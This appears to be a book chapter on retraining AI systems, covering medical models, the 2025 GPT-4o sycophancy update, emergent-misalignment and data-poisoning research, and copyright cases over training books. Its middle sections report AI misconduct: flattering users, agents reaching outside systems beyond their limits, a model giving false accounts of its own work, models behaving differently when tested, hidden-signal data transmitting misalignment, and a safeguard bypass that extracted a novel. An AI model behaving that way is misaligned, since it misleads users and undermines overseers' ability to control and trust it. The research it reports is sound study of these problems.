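Freezing a network keeps the approved version in use and lets doctors build up experience with it. It also avoids two dangers of continued learning: the network may lose old abilities as it learns from new examples, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, and someone may feed it false training data. Such data can affect everything the system does afterwards, whereas tampering with a frozen network's inputs affects only individual outputs.

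But a model with frozen weights can still make new mistakes when the hospital's patients change. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose such a change causes the old model to make 40 new mistakes in addition to the familiar 100. If the doctor catches none of the new ones, the team makes 60 errors, compared with 46 after the update, provided the updated model still makes only 70 mistakes on the changed patients. A regulator that refuses every update therefore also leaves patients with risks that the original test did not measure.

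The Toronto study supports updating, though less strongly than its figures suggest. Subasri and colleagues simulated using a network on records from 2019 and 2020, and retrained it when a monitoring program detected a shift. The program looked for changes in the network's outputs, so it could detect a shift before anyone knew which patients had died. The updated network did better during the pandemic than one that was not updated, but the reported AUC gain of 0.44 is implausibly large, since a perfect model scores only 0.5 higher than guessing. Training for too long on the new data also caused catastrophic forgetting.

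For most hospital software, occasional updates seem better than no updates or continuous learning. The maker can test each new version on recent patients and on older cases that the previous version handled well. Before using it, hospitals can run it without showing doctors its outputs, which Finlayson and colleagues recommend when a model moves to a new setting. If resetting a cut-off score is enough, as with the mammograms, the maker need not retrain the network. Continuous learning is harder to justify because it leaves no fixed version for the maker to test or doctors to get to know. The case for it is strongest in devices that adapt to one person, such as an implant that predicts epileptic seizures, because a version that suits the average patient may work poorly for that person.

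Sometimes no safe update is available. Michigan switched off its sepsis alert three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient entered the hospital, when few records of such patients existed to learn from. A change control plan could prepare for this by stating how large an increase in alerts or errors should lead a hospital to stop using the software, and who has the authority to decide.

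## Chatbots whose behaviour changed more than retraining intended

The effects of retraining are harder to check in a chatbot, which answers questions on almost any subject, than in a sepsis alert, which has one task. Retraining can change a chatbot's answers in places where nobody thought to look. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users. Two months earlier, researchers had reported that training a chatbot to write unsafe computer code also made it recommend crimes and praise Nazis.

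### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the language model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of what went wrong. In a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

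The cause was how OpenAI rates answers during training. After a model has learned to predict text, the company fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

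Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes could still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the rating, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.84 to 0.74. Now suppose each of two changes adds 15 percentage points to the weight of approval. With either change alone, approval counts for 35% and the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.795 to 0.77. With both, approval counts for 50% and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.75. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although neither change would have done so alone.

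OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it has not given the actual weights in either account, so outsiders cannot check it.

### Good scores and a bad feeling

OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding, generally looked good. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

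The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings of this kind. A model trained to win approval will tend to score well on such a measure, even with new users, whether or not its answers have improved.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against good scores and satisfied users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers' impression deserved more weight despite its vagueness, because their judgment was the only check that could detect a fault nobody had defined in advance. OpenAI's choice is still easy to understand, since a vague feeling is a poor reason to discard months of work.

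By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It could do this without understanding the failure because it still had the old weights.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it concluded that no launch should be treated as small.

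### From insecure code to harmful advice

Flattery is an understandable result of rewarding answers that people approve of, but it is much harder to see why training a model on bad code should change what it says about humanity.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without any warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new tasks. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others offered plainly illegal advice. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate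 of harmful answers was about 50%.

The researchers named this effect *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against its makers' intentions, for example by trying to harm its user. They first reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published the extended study in January 2026. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts who were surveyed failed to predict the result. They did not foresee this kind of behaviour, whereas the makers of the image classifiers knew what an error would look like, even though they could not say which picture would cause one.

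Betley and colleagues used three comparisons to test simpler explanations:

| Training data | Result | Explanation it tells against |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of tasks, answered with secure code | No similar effect | Any fine-tuning on code causes it |
| Examples of obeying harmful requests | The model obeys such requests but does not become broadly misaligned | The model has merely lost its habit of refusing |
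| The same insecure code, which the user has asked for, for instance to teach a class | No similar effect | Insecure code is enough by itself |

The second comparison is especially informative because the model trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions. From the third, the researchers inferred that the effect depends on the intention the training answers seem to express. Secretly adding a flaw to someone's program looks malicious, but supplying one for a lesson does not.

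They also found the effect in a network that had received no training as an assistant, so safety training cannot be its only cause. The effect does not require training on code either. In another experiment, they told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 sequences, leaving out the instruction. The sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the copy gave some harmful answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training examples.

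Removing suspicious numbers from training data may not prevent misalignment. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took number sequences from a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and discarded any that contained one of 34 such numbers. Training a model on the rest could still make it misaligned, even though a person checking the data for harmful content would find only numbers.

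One of the three comparisons looks less clear-cut since Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the classroom version with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The model behaved well on the usual questions, but when the researchers presented them as material for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o under the same conditions. An innocent explanation in the training data may therefore confine misalignment to certain prompts instead of preventing it, at least in some models.

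### Doubts about the numbers

Other groups have reproduced the basic result. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did so by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice. They also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers. Much of the evidence comes from artificial data, however, and when they used mistaken answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

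The size of the effect depends a great deal on how researchers measure it. They usually use another language model to classify answers as misaligned or not. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers with different judging models and cut-off rules, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design produced a misalignment rate of 5.88%, and training on toilet-related texts produced 4.52%. Some of what researchers report as emergent misalignment may therefore be a general disturbance that any unusual data would cause. This doesn't refute Betley and colleagues' result, because their secure-code model went through similar training and answered normally. But without such a comparison, a rate of 5% is hard to interpret.

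Findings also differ on which models are most at risk. Betley and colleagues found higher rates in more capable models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open models and thirteen sets of training data, found no clear relationship with size. It also found that a low overall rate could hide a large change in one kind of behaviour, and that the rise in deception was particularly consistent.

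Even a reliable rate would not measure how much harm a model would do in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues concede that their questions may not predict such harm, and the models in these experiments are now old.

### Finding a villain in the network

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few patterns, called features, chosen from a large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers that can be present more or less strongly, and people try to work out its meaning by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

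The researchers ran 44 test prompts through the models and picked out about 1,000 features that had become stronger after fine-tuning. A feature could have grown stronger without affecting the answers, so they tested each one by adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations while it was writing. They kept the ten that did most to make its answers harmful without making too many of them incoherent. Subtracting these features from misaligned models reduced the harmful answers.

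Wang and colleagues called the most powerful of the ten features "toxic persona". It was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. When they amplified it enough, ordinary GPT-4o answered like a comic-book villain.

Narrow training may have broad effects because a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing can imitate many kinds of character. Training on sabotaged code strengthens anything that makes such code more likely, including imitating a villain, and a villain also gives bad advice about money and marriage. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* helps explain why the effects spread beyond code. A model can learn the narrow task alone, but general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution.

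The explanation is incomplete. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which depended on other features, including one for sarcasm. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours seen in any of the fine-tuned models.

### Measuring a trait with a vector

Researchers working with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, developed a simpler method in 2025. They started with a trait they could name, such as sycophancy, instead of searching millions of features. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), they prompted a model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and compared its activations. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a *persona vector*, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

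Suppose that a layer produces only two numbers instead of thousands. They average (5, 6) when the model flatters and (2, 2) when it does not, so the persona vector is

(5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

Multiplying a set of activations by the matching numbers in the vector, adding the results and dividing by the vector's length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, shows how far the activations lie in this direction. The normal average scores (2 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5 = 2.8 and the flattering one scores 7.8. If the average after retraining is (3.5, 4), it scores 5.3, so the model has moved halfway towards flattery. Its maker could treat this as a warning, or subtract half the vector from the activations whenever the model answers, which brings the average back to (2, 2).

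*Where is the Mind?* reports that such vectors predicted and controlled the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning produced. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) describes a way to use them during training, in which the developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trains on the risky data, then removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training should build less of it into the weights.

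To use a vector, someone must still think of the trait first. A vector for sycophancy might have warned OpenAI in April 2025, but a company that had not thought to test for sycophancy would probably not have thought to check the vector either. The sparse autoencoder requires less foresight. When Wang and colleagues used only the fine-tuning data, without their test prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the 100 that had changed most. A careful reader of those 100 might have recognised the danger, but the researchers did not test whether they could have confirmed it without knowing what behaviour to look for.

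### Early warnings and incomplete repairs

Looking inside a model can reveal a change that its answers do not yet show. Wang and colleagues retrained models on good and bad examples mixed in different proportions. The toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also stronger in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

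Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model trained on insecure code by giving it 35 further training steps on secure code, with four examples in each. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training it on good health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But on a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

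Later experiments suggest that this recovery is less reliable than it looked. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to correct it, and it then resisted a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. They studied only one model in depth, but their result shows that an accidental feature of the data can easily make a model appear repaired.

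Dubiński and colleagues found a different weakness when they retrained misaligned copies of GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful and harmless answers. Afterwards, only about 0.1% of the copies' answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 0.41% when the researchers asked for answers in the form of Python code, as in the original training data. That is still low, but the original GPT-4o's rate was zero.

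Another proposed remedy, mixing good examples in with the bad, hid much more of the misalignment. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python format, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

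Chatbots are generally sensitive to wording, but these triggers come from the training data, so someone who knew the data could guess many of them.

The third remedy that Dubiński and colleagues examined is *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. In one test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the resulting models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual format. Training with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the prompt included that instruction again, the rate was close to 100%. Even telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the Hitler persona. A different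 inoculating instruction worked much better, so the result does not rule out the method.

All three remedies still reduced bad behaviour overall, so they are worth using. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. But a developer who applies a remedy and sees a clean result on the standard test may wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

### How much opacity remains

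The Pittsburgh researchers rejected their pneumonia network partly because they had no good way to search its weights for dangerous patterns. Wang and colleagues were able to do something like this search in a far larger network. They found an understandable explanation for why a model had turned malicious, and tested it by intervening. This is progress against the kind of opacity that defeats even experts.

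The answer explains a general tendency, but it would not explain why a model had rejected a particular loan applicant. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew about the bad behaviour, a grading model could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. The April 2025 update, by contrast, combined many changes, and nobody had yet named the fault in it.

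Results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If this holds more widely, developers might anticipate some failures before they retrain a model. Earlier research had reported a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes as misalignment set in, but Rao and colleagues found that this signal did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

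*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to map the traits of open models. With a vector from a related model, it recovers even some traits that the standard method cannot extract. It is not yet known whether such a map stays accurate after fine-tuning, which is the crucial question for retrained models. If the map changes with each update, the developer has to redo it, and old measurements may mislead.

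Gupta and colleagues also warn that detectors meant to recognise deception in a model's activations may react to villains, role play or dramatic vocabulary in an honest text. They cite work from 2025 in which interpretability methods produced explanations even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A convincing account of a network's inner workings can therefore be false, and researchers need to test it as strictly as any other claim.

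People disagree about whether better tools could eventually remove this opacity altogether. Those who doubt it can extend Rudin's point about explanations and argue that any account short enough for a person to grasp must leave something out. They can also cite the 2025 work, which found that several different mechanisms can produce exactly the same outputs, so outputs alone can't show which mechanism produced them.

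The first argument seems right about a complete explanation of a very large network, but few decisions require one. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to know, for example, whether the model has become more deceptive. The second argument is weaker against experiments that change the activations directly, because two mechanisms with the same normal outputs may respond differently to those changes. Some opacity may well be permanent, even as particular questions become easier to answer. At present, interpretability is most useful as an extra test. It can detect problems that ordinary tests miss, but finding none is only weak evidence that none exist.

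### Agents outside their limits, and a model held back

In 2026, several of OpenAI's AI agents went beyond what they were supposed to do. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation reached outside systems and gained access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that another experimental model accessed an Australian health database. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be training offline contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and other work with tools for its most capable models.

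These reports show that testing before release cannot prevent all harm, because a capable agent can do harm during training or the test itself. They do not establish that retraining caused the behaviour they describe.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, continued without asking for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. But it gave up less often on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. The persistence, which users would have welcomed, may therefore have been connected with the faults, much as the flattery of 2025 came with good user ratings.

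This time the company had tests for the relevant behaviour and acted on the results before the public received the model, a clear improvement on April 2025. It is harder to judge how good the tests were, because the account comes from OpenAI and the Wall Street Journal's report. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that this report did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model had done worse.

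### What a passed test shows about a retrained model

Passing a test is evidence only about the behaviour the test measures, on prompts like those it contains. The GPT-4o update passed because nobody had measured sycophancy, and the standard questions put to Dubiński and colleagues' models lacked the cue that triggered the changed behaviour. Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

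More test questions of the same kind can still miss a fault that appears only with a rare cue. Suppose that a retrained model gives harmful answers to 20% of prompts that contain some cue, and to no others. If one user prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, 0.02% of all answers are harmful. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts would then have an 82% chance of finding no harmful answers, but a model that receives 10 million prompts a day would give about 2,000 of them daily. If every test prompt contained the cue, a test with only 50 prompts would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of missing the fault.

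A model's maker has a better idea than outsiders of what to look for, because it knows what it changed and can search the new training data for likely cues. It can put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare their internal features as well as their answers. If users' approval was part of the training signal, it can judge the result by some other measure. These checks would not reliably catch a fault like the one that passed through harmless-looking numbers, because a reader could not detect it in the data. For such faults, a company must notice the trouble early and be able to restore the earlier version, as OpenAI did within four days in April 2025. Restoring the old weights can correct a chatbot's manners, but it cannot undo actions an agent has already taken.

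## Books copied to train language models

Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to change GPT-4o's character, but building such a model takes trillions of words. Many of those words come from books used without their authors' permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites, even though the judge had already ruled that training a model on books was lawful.

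### Why more text helps, and helps less each time

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if p was 1/2 and 4.61 if p was 1/100. A model learns common phrases early because it sees them often, but most names, facts and turns of phrase are rare. An expression that occurs once in 100 million words will occur about ten times in a billion words and 10,000 times in a trillion.

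In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their average error:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can always guess the next word. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third (the data term) shrinks as the text grows.

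Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.285, so ten times as much text reduces the data term to 10^(−0.285), or 52%, of its previous value. If the term starts at 0.20, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.096. The second lowers it by only 0.050, although it requires ten times as much additional text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated β at about 0.366, which would leave 43% of the term after each tenfold increase. Halving the term takes about 11 times as much text under the original estimate and about seven times as much under the new one. A variant of the formula in *Skaling* (2026) gives better predictions for larger amounts of text on one collection of training runs.

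The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed amount of computing, doubling the size of the network means halving the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best balance was about 20 tokens per weight. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat a much larger model, Gopher. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gopher and GPT-3 had only one or two tokens per weight, so their makers had used far too little text for networks of that size.

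Twenty tokens per weight is the cheapest ratio for training a model, but a company also pays to run the model for its users. A smaller network costs less to run, and training it on more text can make up for its size, so making chatbots cheaper can increase the demand for text. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that a small model's error was still falling at 10,000 tokens per weight.

### How much language a child needs

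By a common estimate, a child has heard or read fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is more than 10,000 times as many. Someone reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 7,600 years to read them. In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 270,000 times the child's total. Many companies no longer publish such figures, so the newest models may have been trained on more.

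The comparison is somewhat unfair. A child also sees and handles things, asks questions and gets corrected, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. A model learns dozens of languages, a good deal of law and several programming languages, which is more than any 13-year-old knows. But children show that people can learn to speak and reason from far less text. The need for trillions of words comes from the present method of training, which matters when a company defends copying as necessary.

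### How Anthropic got its books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his June 2025 order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million from another pirate library. Anthropic could have bought many of these books, but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

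Anthropic later became warier of training on pirated books, though it kept them. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of printed books instead, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

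Engineers chose different sets of books from this library to train different models. They especially valued well-written books, because customers wanted Claude to write well. Alsup accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without the authors' books, or without any books, but this would have cost more, for instance to pay staff to write good examples.

### What the judge allowed

American law permits some copying without a licence as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market. Copying has a better chance if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. Alsup considered three sets of copies separately:

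| Copies | Fair use? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Made to train models | Yes | The models produce new text, and nobody claimed that Claude had given users copies of the books |
| Scanned from printed books that Anthropic had bought | Yes | Each scan replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company |
| Pirated for the library | No | They took the place of sales, and Anthropic kept them whether or not it trained on them |

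Alsup assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word. He thought this did not matter, because software filtered the output before it reached users, and the authors did not allege that any infringing copy had got through. If one had, he wrote, "this would be a different case". He also doubted that any company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it trained on the copy immediately and then deleted it, but he did not have to decide that point.

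### The settlement

Anthropic was due to go on trial in December 2025 over the pirated copies. It faced potential damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. In September 2025, it settled for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and promised to destroy the pirated files. The deal covers only past copying. It does not settle claims about what the models write or set up a licensing scheme for the future, according to Mondaq's *What You Need To Know About The Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*.

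A second judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, rejecting objections that the sum was too small. Farrell (2026) reports in *Anthropic literary piracy settlement finalized* that it covers more than 480,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some of them are suing separately.

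According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were due in the week of 23 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026) reports that the novelist Courtney Milan said her payment had arrived and put the first instalment at about $2,200 per book, to be split among the book's rights holders.

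Anthropic is paying for pirating the books, not for training on them. On Alsup's reading of the law, it would have owed these authors nothing if it had bought a second-hand copy of each book in 2021.

### A Munich court on memorised lyrics

On 11 November 2025, a court in Munich, Germany, reached a very different result. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. ChatGPT could reproduce large parts of them almost exactly when a user simply asked for the words of a song. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns instead of texts, and that the user who writes the prompt controls the answer.

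According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that lyrics count as copied if they are fixed in a model's weights in any mathematical form from which people can recover them. GEMA did not have to identify which weights held them. EU law allows some copying for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections), but the judges thought this covered temporary analysis and not a lasting copy inside a model. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that they also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed, and Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) quotes its complaint that the court misunderstood how the models work.

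The Munich ruling differs from Alsup's partly because the evidence was different. ChatGPT users could get the lyrics, whereas nobody alleged that Claude users could get the novels. But the courts also disagree about texts stored in a model. Alsup assumed that Claude contained the books and still found the training fair, while the Munich court treated a memorised text as an infringing copy.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

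Researchers can test OpenAI's claim that models keep only patterns. They give the model a passage from a book and calculate the probability that it will continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If each correct token has a probability of 0.5, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. If each has a probability of 0.99, the figure is 61%. General knowledge of English will not make every word of an unfamiliar page 99% certain, so a high result is good evidence that the model has memorised that page.

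In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel. When the researchers gave it the opening words and always chose the most probable next token, it produced almost the entire book.

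Commercial chatbots have filters, but these can fail. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, including Cooper, reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the same novel after they bypassed its safeguards. This weakens the factual assumption behind Alsup's ruling, although few readers would do this to get a book they could borrow from a library. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in a brief supporting OpenAI that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026).

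OpenAI is right that a model cannot store everything. Chinchilla has one weight for every 20 tokens, or about 80 characters, of training text. A weight typically takes up as much memory as two characters, so even excellent compression could not fit all the text in. But the model has plenty of room for some of it. Each time a passage recurs in training, the adjustments to the weights make its exact wording more probable. People quote and copy bestsellers all over the web, which probably explains why famous books are more at risk of being memorized than obscure ones.

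A low rate of memorisation can still affect many authors. If a model memorised one book in 1,000 from a library of seven million, it would hold 7,000 books. The defence that a model keeps only general patterns may be accurate for most novels, but it is false as a general claim.

### Where other courts stand

The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which sells a music generator. It found that Suno had infringed copyright both by training on songs and by storing them in its model. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an imperfect copy, and rejected Suno's defence under American fair use law partly because the company had got around YouTube's download restrictions. Rath's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrecht gegen KI-Musikfirma* (2026) reports that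 Suno must pay damages. An English court had earlier taken the opposite view of what a model contains, in the picture agency Getty's case against Stability AI.

American law is also unsettled. The first appeal court ruling on AI training, in 2026, went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on thousands of summaries of legal points written by the owner of Westlaw, a rival research service. The court found this unfair partly because ROSS could have used the court decisions themselves, which were free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote, according to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. The judges expressly distinguished the case from ones involving generative AI, because ROSS's tool only retrieved existing passages.

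In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a trial judge found Meta's training fair on the evidence he had, but warned that large numbers of competing AI-written works could change the result in a better-prepared case (Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026). In the largest dispute, which is still undecided, authors and newspapers, including the New York Times, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. In September 2026 the parties asked the judge to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he has since admitted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The US Justice Department has sided with the developers (Eslinger, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*, 2026).

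### Taking without asking

A court can decide what the law permits without deciding whether authors have a moral complaint. Authors object to several different things, and a good reply to one objection may not answer another.

Brittany Newell, a San Francisco novelist, told Farrell she was surprised to find her 2017 book *Oola* in the lawsuit's database, because she had assumed companies would use great or popular books. She did not agree to the use and might never have learned of it without the lawsuit. Outsiders generally cannot tell from a model's weights whether it trained on a particular book. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing what several of its training sets contained, but took it back during the case.

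The best reply is that nobody needs an author's permission to learn from her book. People can read novels, remember their themes and solutions, and use them in their own writing. Alsup relied on this comparison with human readers.

The comparison shows that learning from a book without permission is not wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that a company may train a model that way. People are free to learn from what they read because thinking is part of their lives, and controlling it would be a serious intrusion. A language model has no obvious claim of this kind, so the case for letting it learn has to rest on the interests of the people who build and use it. Those interests are real, but a company could serve them while letting authors refuse.

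AI companies would lose very little if few authors refused to let their books be used for training. Alsup reasoned that, because Anthropic needed so many books, using any one of them was about as reasonable as using the next. But if no single book matters, the company can also easily do without the books of people who object. Sag argues that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible. That is a good argument against requiring companies to ask everyone first, but a much weaker one against a working opt-out system.

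### Taking without paying

A reader pays for a book at most once, and Alsup thought it would be "unthinkable" to charge her each time she remembers it or draws on it. Anthropic also paid for its printed copies. Many were second-hand, so the authors received nothing from those sales, just as they receive nothing when a person buys a used paperback.

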